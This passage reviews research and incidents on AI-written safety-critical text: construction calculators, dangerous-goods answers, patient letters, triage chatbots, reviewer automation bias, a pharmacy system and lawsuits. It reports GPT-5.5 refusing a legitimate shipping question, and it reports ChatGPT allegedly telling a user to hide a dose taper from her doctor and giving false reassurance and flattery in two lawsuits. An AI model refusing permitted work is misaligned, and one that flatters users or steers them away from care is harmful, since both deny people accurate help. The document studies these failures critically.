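People on building sites can now ask a model for a small program that checks whether a trench or scaffold is safe. Such a program gives safety-critical instructions, but its user usually can't check its calculations. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, collected 450 of these programs from three small models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another model wrote the 150 requests, imitating safety managers, foremen and workers.

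Of the 450 programs, 85.3% ran, but only 16.0% had basic error handling, such as for letters typed where a number belongs. Among the programs that ran, 45.3% broke OSHA's rules. This is a worse problem than poor error handling, because users can at least see when a program crashes. GPT-4o-mini's programs ran most often (94.7%), but those that ran were the most likely to be wrong (56.3%).

In one case, a foreman asks whether scaffold planks will hold two men. The program assumes that the men weigh 180 pounds each, or 360 in total, and that the planks can bear 500 pounds, so it answers that the planks are safe. OSHA requires a scaffold to support four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds in this case. Another program rates a ten-foot-deep trench in moderately stable soil as safe without any protection against collapse. OSHA requires protection in trenches five feet deep or more, unless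 the trench is entirely in stable rock.

A third program correctly rejects a guardrail, but for the wrong reason. In its made-up example, the rail can withstand 500 newtons and the worker weighs 687 newtons, so the program rejects the rail as too weak for that worker. OSHA requires a guardrail to withstand at least 890 newtons, regardless of the worker's weight. The program would approve the same rail for a 50 kg worker, who weighs about 490 newtons, but a reviewer who tried only the first case would have missed this error and passed the program.

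The overall failure rate is less certain than these examples, which Uddin checked against the regulations. A model did the main grading, relying on its training for OSHA's rules, and the two people who checked a sample were software developers, not safety specialists. Uddin had also told the models to fill in missing values so that the programs would run. This probably increased the share of programs that relied on invented site data, which was 64.7% for safety managers' requests and 87.3% for workers' vaguer ones. The instruction was the same for both groups, though, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

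Uddin proposes that experts write and check the calculations once, in a fixed program. A model would only interpret the user's request and pass the numbers to the program, which would prompt for any that were missing. Nobody has yet tested whether this reduces errors, but it would prevent the model from making up a safety factor.

### Guidance on shipping dangerous goods

The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code governs how companies classify, pack and load hazardous cargo on ships. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,678 questions about the Code in April and May 2026. Most of the team work for NCB Hazcheck, a company that trains people in the Code and receives a growing number of requests to check AI answers.

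The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 95.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an estimated 83.8% for people taking the company's courses. The human figure is approximate because the company does not record failing scores. It also reflects only what people remember, although they can look up answers at work. When Thomas and colleagues removed the answer options, the model's best score fell to 86.5%.

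All the models were weaker on stowage (where cargo may go on the ship) and segregation (which cargo must be kept apart). Across all models and settings, scores averaged about 50% on the course topics covering loading and segregation on board, and 82% to 85% on the easiest topics, such as classification. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified every primary hazard class correctly but only 51.5% of the stowage codes, some of which require stowing cargo away from living quarters or sources of heat. A model could therefore describe a chemical's hazard correctly and still assign its container to a dangerous place.

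Models were worst at naming the section of the Code that contained an answer. The highest score was 36.8%, so a reviewer shouldn't trust a reference that a model gives from memory. Some models also refused legitimate questions. GPT-5.5, for example, would not answer one about nitroglycerin, although someone who has to ship it may need the answer.

In *ChEmREF* (2025), an older test on chemical emergencies, the best models scored 52.7% on recommendations such as evacuation distances and 63.9% on hazardous-materials exams.

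### Source documents compared with memory

Thomas and colleagues also tested three smaller models with and without web search. The lookup questions asked for entries in the Code's list of dangerous goods, such as the official name for a given United Nations number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Lookup, memory | Lookup, search | Multiple choice, memory | Multiple choice, search |
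|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 69.3 | 57.9 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2 | 81.9 | 53.6 | 53.2 |

Search raised the average lookup score by 25 points and left the average multiple-choice score almost unchanged. The answer to a lookup question is in one row of a table, so the model mainly has to find that row. Many of the multiple-choice questions probably require the model to understand and combine rules, and search helps less with that. The Code is also sold rather than published openly, and the models had only what they could find on the web. A shipping company that supplied the official text might see a larger improvement.

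How a deployer gives a model its source material affects how easily someone can check the answer. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) describes a system that finds the relevant pages of the maintenance manual for a Cessna 172, a small aircraft, and has a model answer from them. The researchers preferred this to uploading the whole manual because a mechanic can see which pages an answer came from. They had also noticed several typographical errors in test material that a model wrote from the uploaded manual.

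A model can change the meaning of a procedure even when it works from the right page. If the procedure says that a mechanic "shall" lock a valve and the model writes "should", a mandatory step becomes a recommendation.

### Manuals, maintenance procedures and data sheets

Direct evaluations of AI-written product manuals are scarce. D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, describe one of the more careful designs, which builds an assembly manual from the engineer's computer model of the product:

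1. Software extracts the parts, their quantities and materials, and the constraints on how they fit together.
2. A fixed procedure, with no language model involved, puts the parts in an order that satisfies the constraints. It flags any point where more than one part could come next.
3. The language model writes one sentence for each step, using only the data for that step. It must copy names, quantities and tightening torques exactly, and may give only the safety advice already attached to the step.
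4. Automated checks look for problems, and a person must resolve every flag before the software will export the manual.

The third step should prevent invented warnings, but it also keeps the model from adding any the engineers forgot, so the manual still depends on the hazard analysis.

D'Souza and colleagues tried the system on a single product with six parts. The system kept the stored order and carried the quantity, material and torque into the finished page. The trial did not test the first step properly, because the software used a built-in description of the product instead of reading a real design file. The system also doesn't check whether the worker can physically get each part into place.

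Earlier research on assembly instructions has similar limits. D'Souza and colleagues describe one study that scored texts by how closely their wording matched reference texts, and another that checked the order, operation and position of components in 50 simulated products. *Automatic Creation of Assembly Instructions by Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports that inconsistent quality still hindered practical use even when the model worked from retrieved documents. Öner and Bengi had graduate students use ChatGPT to draft parts of a Turkish user manual, with prompts based on IEC/IEEE 82079-1, and then assess and revise the drafts. The students were taking a course on translation standards, so they were better able to judge the language than to notice a missing hazard.

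The available tests for factory work and chemicals mostly measure how well models read existing documents. In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), experts compared two versions of a chatbot on ten questions, such as which safety modes a robot arm has, without knowing which version gave which answer. This can show which version is better, but ten questions are too few to show that either is safe. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) tests whether models can extract information from safety data sheets, the documents that describe a chemical's hazards and the protection it requires. A model that can find the required type of glove on an existing sheet might still give the wrong type when it writes a new sheet.

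A larger study, *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Technicians with more than ten years' experience wrote the reference answers, but a model did the grading. The models often recommended risky recovery steps before the user had secured the data, so even a correct step could destroy it. They also had difficulty with battery safety, and their computer advice often left out critical next steps. GPT-5.4 did best overall. The models generally did worse in Bangla than in English, so a manufacturer that checks only the English version of its repair instructions could miss errors in other languages.

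## Trials with patients, the public and professional reviewers

Expert reviews don't show whether readers understand AI-written text. Researchers have tested this with patients, patient actors and members of the public. Readers generally did better with a model's version of a letter than with the original, but gained little from talking to a chatbot. Researchers have also tested the doctors who are supposed to catch a model's mistakes before a patient sees them, and these doctors missed many of the errors.

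### Hospital letters rewritten for patients

*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary German discharge letters with versions that GPT-4 had rewritten for patients. Forty-eight trained patient actors each played someone with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or diabetic kidney disease. They read both versions in random order and answered open questions after each one, with the letter still on screen. Doctors had listed 24 safety-related facts for each disease, such as a change of medicine or a warning symptom. Two clinicians scored how many of these facts the actors reported, without knowing which version the answers were about.

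The actors fully reported 45.7% of the facts after reading GPT-4's letter and 38.5% after reading the ordinary one. They entirely missed 24.3% with GPT-4's letter and 34.8% with the ordinary one. The table shows the share fully reported for each topic.

| Topic | Ordinary letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
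| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

The gain for medication was probably large because GPT-4 explained in a sentence what each drug was for, while the ordinary letter only listed the drugs in a table. The gains were small for facts that require the reader to connect a symptom with an action, such as treating low blood sugar when trembling signals it. Many warnings require this connection, so plainer wording may help least with the part of the letter meant to prevent an emergency.

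GPT-4 also dropped five of the 72 facts when it rewrote the letters. Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the main comparison, so the figures above cover only the other 67. If we count the five as missed by everyone who read GPT-4's letter, the share fully reported falls to about 42.5%. The advantage over the ordinary letter then shrinks from seven percentage points to about four, assuming the five facts were about as easy to find in the ordinary letter as the rest. Holderried and colleagues report that the overall pattern stayed the same with all 72 included. A doctor who noticed the omissions could have restored the five facts before sending the letter.

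Real patients also understood GPT-4's versions better. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 553 patients of the Duke University health system read four discharge summaries each, two in the original wording and two in GPT-4's. The summaries covered pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. After each one, the patients answered four multiple-choice questions about why the hospital had admitted the person, what happened there, what medication the person needed afterwards and why they needed a follow-up appointment. The average score was 1.9 out of 4 for the original summaries and 3.1 for GPT-4's, and the average reading time fell from 324 seconds to 158.

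The rewritten summaries also narrowed the gap between Black and white patients' scores. After allowing for other factors linked to health literacy, Kumar and colleagues found that Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the originals and 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions. But many of the people who might benefit most dropped out. According to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research, 1,039 people enrolled, and those who didn't finish were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. The patients also read about someone else's illness, and may take in less when they have just heard bad news about their own.

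Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, used GPT-4's text without human corrections. They ran one study with 341 Italian-speaking adults recruited online and another with 791 medical and nursing students in Turin. Participants received either GPT-4's letter or the original, depending on whether their age was odd or even. In the first study, the median score was 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with the original. Among adults in that study with no background in healthcare, the medians were 3.5 and 1. In the second study, the median was 4 out of 6 with GPT-4's letter and 3 with the original.

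GPT-4's letter in the first study scored as slightly harder to read than the original on an Italian readability formula. A hospital that used the formula to choose between the letters would have picked the one that people understood less well. GPT-4's letter did not significantly help people find the follow-up appointment date in either study. Each study used a single invented letter, and about a quarter of the people in the first study did not finish the comprehension questions.

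An earlier blinded survey, *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found a smaller benefit. For example, 69% of people found GPT's section on medicines clear, compared with 58% for the standard one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey asked people to rate the text and did not test what they had learned. In the pill-bottle experiments, many patients could repeat a direction correctly but could not count out the tablets, so ratings alone are weak evidence for or against GPT's instructions.

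The results of these four projects support using a model to draft patient letters, especially the section on medicines, provided someone checks for anything the model has left out. None of the projects tracked whether patients took the right dose at home or called a doctor in time.

### Conversations between the public and chatbots

A letter gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot's advice depends on what the user tells it. A parent who asks how much fever syrup to give without mentioning that the child is a 6 kg baby may be told to give twice the right dose.

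In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios in which they had fallen ill at home. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. One randomly chosen group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

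When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which worked without the models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often, so the models did not measurably help people with either task.

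Bean and colleagues then examined where the conversations had gone wrong. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

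People also had trouble using the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were right, only slightly better than choosing at random from the suggestions. More correct answers were lost when people chose among the suggestions than when they described their symptoms.

Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

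The experiment took place in 2024, and current models are much stronger. A newer chatbot may be better at asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, and may give fewer wrong suggestions. Higher exam scores wouldn't show this improvement, though, because in several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe them more fully, or be too frightened to read the answer carefully.

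### Simulated patients

Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the patient. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 18 models explained real discharge notes to simulated patients. These patients varied in health literacy (high or low), education and manner (neutral, anxious or evasive). Each then took a multiple-choice exam based on the conversation. Simulated patients taught by GPT-5-mini got 84.9% of the answers right, compared with 71.9% for GPT-4o and 61.0% for GPT-3.5.

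These scores probably overstate how much the simulated patients learned from the explanations. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was only 4.2% accurate when filling in a checklist of the discharge plan, but its patients still scored 52.9% on the exam. Each question had three options, so guessing alone would give about 33%. The rest may have come partly from medical knowledge that the model playing the patients already had, which a real patient with low health literacy would lack.

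Bean and colleagues tested whether models could replace human participants by repeating their experiment with a model in place of each person. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both higher than the rates for real people. They also behaved too uniformly, with either all ten or none choosing the right action in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results only weakly predicted where real people would struggle to choose an action, and didn't predict at all where they would struggle to name a condition.

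A hospital that relies on simulated patients could therefore approve instructions that real patients don't understand, or rewrite the wrong passages. The comparison isn't exact, because in DischargeSim the model already has the medical record and doesn't depend on the patient to describe the illness. But the patient still has to understand and use the explanation, and Bean and colleagues' participants had more trouble with that than with describing their illness.

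Yao and colleagues acknowledge that scripted patients may not be as varied or unpredictable as real ones, and suggest using patient actors. The program that graded the conversations agreed with clinicians' preferences in about 80% of cases, but this doesn't show whether the simulated patients understand and forget things as real patients do. Simulations are still a cheap way to reject a model that explains badly before testing a better one on people.

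### Automation bias

Many deployers rely on a professional to catch the model's errors, but automation bias makes this check less reliable. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using computer advice, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a pharmacist might approve "15 mL" on a syrup label even though the prescription says 5 mL. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. The same pharmacist might forget the six-hour interval between doses because the draft doesn't mention it.

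*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
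|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The exact figures may not apply to a real product, which would probably make fewer mistakes. That would mean less harm overall, but might also give radiologists even less reason to check the suggestions.

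*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice from a machine raised the chance of a correct decision about tenfold. Incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. Training reviewers to distrust everything a model writes would therefore be a mistake, because they would lose the benefit of correct advice. They need to know which drafts to check more closely, and fluent wording gives them few clues.

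### Doctors who edit a model's drafts

In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) asked six cancer specialists to reply to realistic but invented patient messages. Each doctor replied to 26 messages alone, then edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 others without knowing who or what had written the drafts. The doctors considered 58% of the 156 drafts acceptable without changes, but judged that 12 (7.7%) could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited.

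The doctors made larger changes to drafts they considered more harmful, so they acted on the dangers they noticed. But the same doctors both rated and edited the drafts, so the study can't show how many dangers they overlooked.

Editing changed the drafts little. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after, while the replies doctors wrote themselves averaged 34. Chen and colleagues found that the edited replies contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own, but were less likely to include a request to come in or an account of what the doctor would do next. The evidence was weaker for urgent visits, with a significant difference in only one of two analyses. A doctor who would have written "come in today" may approve a long, accurate explanation of the symptom that omits that instruction.

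In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that these included factual errors and harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

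Doctors did better in a study of emergency discharge notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, although it involved only one fabrication, a draft's description of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted this, but the least experienced left it in. An audit of 50 drafts also found six omissions. When the doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so those items were probably not critical.

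In a trial, cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical model from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the paper on the trial, concludes that doctors usually identify such hallucinations and that their work contained fewer errors overall with the model's help. However, the 6.5% leaves out any hallucinations that the cardiologists missed.

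In everyday practice, some doctors edit AI-drafted notes far more than others. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that a model had drafted from the audio of consultations. Among 960 notes with data on editing, doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Differences between specialties explain part of this range, and a good draft may need no changes. But a hospital can't assume that doctors review every note with the same care.

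Doctors seem to edit replies to patients more often than they edit these notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in trials of drafting tools in hospitals' own messaging systems, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

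Doctors catch some of the errors in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised names, medication doses and details of tests. But frequent editing alone doesn't prove that doctors catch the errors, because they may only be changing the tone or length.

Two trials in real clinics found no sign that automation bias had harmed patients or changed how doctors worked. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying its assessments. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's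 help and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results are reassuring about advice to clinicians who are seeing a patient themselves, but they are weaker evidence about a doctor who has 40 messages to answer and a finished draft for each.

All of these reviewers worked in healthcare. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A safety engineer may therefore be at least as prone to defer as a doctor, because confirming that a lockout procedure names every power supply can require inspecting the equipment in person.

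### Whether better tools or a second reviewer would help

Evidence is mixed on whether a better interface would help doctors catch more errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of how the AI reached its answer do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations written by the model may also be wrong, even when they are fluent.

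Links to sources may work better, because a reviewer can compare a dose in the draft with the matching line of the prescription in seconds. But a link can't mark a sentence that is missing, and omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from speech. A checklist of required items next to the draft would address omissions more directly.

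The same review cites research in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a word garbled by speech recognition is probably easier to spot than a plausible but invented instruction. Checking also takes time, and clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from translation. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, professional linguists corrected ChatGPT-4o's translations of discharge instructions that averaged 75 words. Evaluators preferred the corrected versions 46.5% of the time and fully professional translations 28.4% of the time. Armenian translations by ChatGPT-4o alone scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations and 3.9 for corrected drafts. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes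 on average, while translating from scratch took 16.8.

Linguists may be better placed than busy doctors because checking the text is their whole task and they have the English original in front of them. But the Somali results suggest that they can also accept too much of a faulty draft. ChatGPT-4o's Somali drafts were among the worst, yet linguists spent only 3.9 minutes on each, compared with 11.2 minutes on each Armenian draft. The corrected Somali versions preserved less of the original information than the professional translations did, though the study doesn't show whether haste was the cause.

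A second reviewer would also catch more errors, though perhaps fewer than a hospital expects. If we pair up the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment at random, a little over 40% of the errors would still get past both members of a pair. The real figure could be higher, because those doctors worked separately, whereas a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the text may check it less carefully. The two checks would be more independent if the second reviewer listed the essential doses, limits and warnings from the patient's record before opening the draft, but this would take up much of the time that the model saved.

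## Systems in use and reported injuries

Amazon Pharmacy has measured how its errors changed when it added a language model to its daily work. For chatbots that advise the public, the evidence of harm comes mostly from lawsuits, news reports and occasional medical case reports.

### Amazon Pharmacy's medication directions

Doctors often write the directions on a prescription in shorthand. At Amazon Pharmacy a technician retypes them as a sentence for the patient, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy records a near miss. Some of these errors could kill a patient, such as typing "daily" instead of "weekly" in the directions for methotrexate.

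Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe a system called MEDIC, which suggests the sentence to the technician. The team, from Amazon and two universities, built it in three stages:

1. Fixed rules put the doctor's shorthand into a standard form.
2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction, which are the verb ("take"), the dose ("one tablet"), the route ("by mouth"), the frequency ("once daily") and any extra information ("for pain").
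3. More fixed rules assemble the parts into a sentence and check them against a database of medicines. The database can also correct a detail, such as "chew" instead of "take".

The model therefore never writes freely, which leaves it little room to invent anything. The system also makes no suggestion at all if any of these conditions applies:

- A part of the direction conflicts with the database.
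- A part has more than one value, such as two different doses.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

These conditions catch gaps and contradictions better than they catch a plausible wrong number. "Take 15 mL by mouth every six hours" has one verb, one dose, one route and one frequency, so it would probably pass even if the child should have 5 mL. A second function compares what the technician typed with what the doctor sent. It flagged 95.1% of a set of past near misses, though it did less well in live use. If the doctor wrote the wrong dose, the two versions match and only the pharmacist can catch the error.

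Pais and colleagues tested MEDIC and two other models on 1,200 prescriptions. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions made 1.51 times as many errors of the kind that cause near misses as MEDIC did. An early version of Claude, prompted with up to ten examples, made at least 4.38 times as many. One of Claude's errors added a bedtime insulin dose that could have been lethal. Current models would probably do much better, so the Claude result is mainly of historical interest.

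The other comparison still shows how much MEDIC gained by stopping. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, the model with 1.5 million examples made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. About three-fifths of that model's errors came from the remaining prescriptions, where MEDIC stopped. The model's confidence scores were misleadingly high, so the pharmacy couldn't have used them to decide when to stop. The comparison slightly favors MEDIC because a stop counts as no error, even though a technician then has to type the direction by hand and may make one.

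In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software, which also combined rules with machine learning. Technicians accepted more of the suggestions and edited the accepted ones 44.3% less.

This is encouraging, but a near miss is an error that a pharmacist caught, so the number would also fall if pharmacists trusted the new sentences more and checked them less. That could also explain why they made fewer edits. Better suggestions probably explain most of the drop. Pais and colleagues had no direct feedback from patients, which might have shown whether more errors were getting through. They also compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have changed too. Amazon kept the error rates confidential, and a one-third cut matters much more if the pharmacy started with 30 near misses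 per thousand prescriptions than if it started with one.

The results cover electronic prescriptions with simple directions, which make up over 98% of the pharmacy's total. They do not cover directions such as "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime", which carry a higher risk.

Later research on prescriptions also favours using a model alongside a professional. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* concludes from earlier studies that models still perform worse than pharmacists. It cites an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

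### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle who had had epilepsy since she was 14. She died in February 2026, after cutting her dose of the seizure drug lamotrigine with ChatGPT's help. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October. No court has yet tested their claims, which include negligence and the unlicensed practice of medicine.

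The evidence of what the chatbot wrote is unusually good. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that The New York Times went through more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 a week, according to *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the New York Times article.

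ChatGPT had advised Wan to work around her doctors even before the lamotrigine plan. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes an exchange in which she asked whether she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT replied that she absolutely could. It called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard of the term, so ChatGPT probably invented it.

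In November 2025 Wan learned that she was losing her job. She worried that lamotrigine was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o then helped her stop taking the drug. The dates and figures below come from EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the complaint says |
|---|---|
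| 16 January | A plan begins that would lower her dose from 400 mg a day to zero in about 25 days |
| Before 29 January | ChatGPT advises her not to tell her doctor about the plan |
| 29 January | She sees the doctor and declines a blood test for lamotrigine, and ChatGPT later praises the decision |
| About 12 February | She dies, with 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre of blood, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14 |

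Her parents also allege that the chatbot sped up the reductions partway through, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

Within days of starting, Wan described confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her earlier seizures. Colliander reports that ChatGPT attributed these to her brain readjusting. The New York Times counted at least 158 times that she raised a concern. The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually didn't. In her last message, on 11 February, she asked about pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that the pain wasn't dangerous.

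The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, or SUDEP. Wan's parents allege that the dose reduction contributed to her death. The low level of medicine in her blood supports their claim, and her messages suggest that her seizures had returned. But SUDEP also kills people who are taking their medicine, and Harrison Dupré reports that Wan was having seizures almost daily around 2021. A court will have to decide whether she would have lived if she had kept taking the full dose.

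OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told The New York Times that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died, and says newer models are better at recognising emergencies.

### How the plan compares with the drug's label

The original schedule was not rapid by the standard of the drug's label, although KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) describes the plan as a rapid taper. EconoTimes reports that the 2025 US label for Lamictal, a brand of lamotrigine, warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures. The label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, by about half each week, unless safety concerns require a faster withdrawal.

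For someone on 400 mg a day, that could mean 200 mg in the first week, 100 mg in the second and then nothing. Under a 25-day plan with roughly equal cuts, she would still be taking about 180 mg a day after two weeks. A reviewer who checked only the length of the schedule against the label would have passed the plan. The alleged acceleration could change this, depending on the size of the later cuts.

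But the label's schedule is for a patient who has a good reason to stop the drug. Wan wanted to stop because she was worried about her speech, and a doctor could have looked into whether lamotrigine was causing the problem and whether a smaller change would help. Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a drug that was clearly working.

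The plan also had no prescriber, and the alleged advice to hide it kept it from the one person who might have stopped it. The blood test she declined on 29 January would probably have shown that her level was falling.

Someone who stops a seizure drug may need another to replace it. The accounts by EconoTimes and Colliander describe Wan's dose going to zero and mention no replacement. An adequate instruction would also have told her what to do if the seizures came back, such as to stop reducing the dose and call her doctor that day. Wan repeatedly asked about such symptoms, and if the reports of the messages are accurate, the chatbot mostly gave her reasons to continue.

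The plan's main faults were therefore omissions and false reassurance about Wan's symptoms. In Gringras's alprazolam scenario, Claude withheld the schedule but gave safety advice, whereas Wan got a schedule and mostly reassurance. A test that only checks whether a model provides a schedule would not detect this difference.

OpenAI's point about newer models is partly relevant. In May 2026 the company announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had 71% fewer factual problems in its health answers, according to *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A more accurate model might not have told Wan that her headache was harmless, but it wouldn't necessarily have asked why she wanted to stop the drug or insisted that she tell her doctor.

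### Winters, Nelson and the bromide case

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida who also used GPT-4o, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that from June 2024 the model diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and gave him a personal recovery plan. According to ArentFox Schiff, he claims the model repeatedly told him that his symptoms, including dizziness and groin tenderness, were not serious. Groin tenderness can be a sign of a blood clot in a leg vein.

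On 13 July 2025 Winters nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. According to his complaint, his doctors blamed the long period of immobility that came from following the chatbot's advice.

ChatGPT at first told Winters to see a physician, but he alleges that it later stopped. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it allegedly replied that most people wouldn't understand what he was doing, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. OpenAI responded that its terms of service prohibit using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. The company also says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

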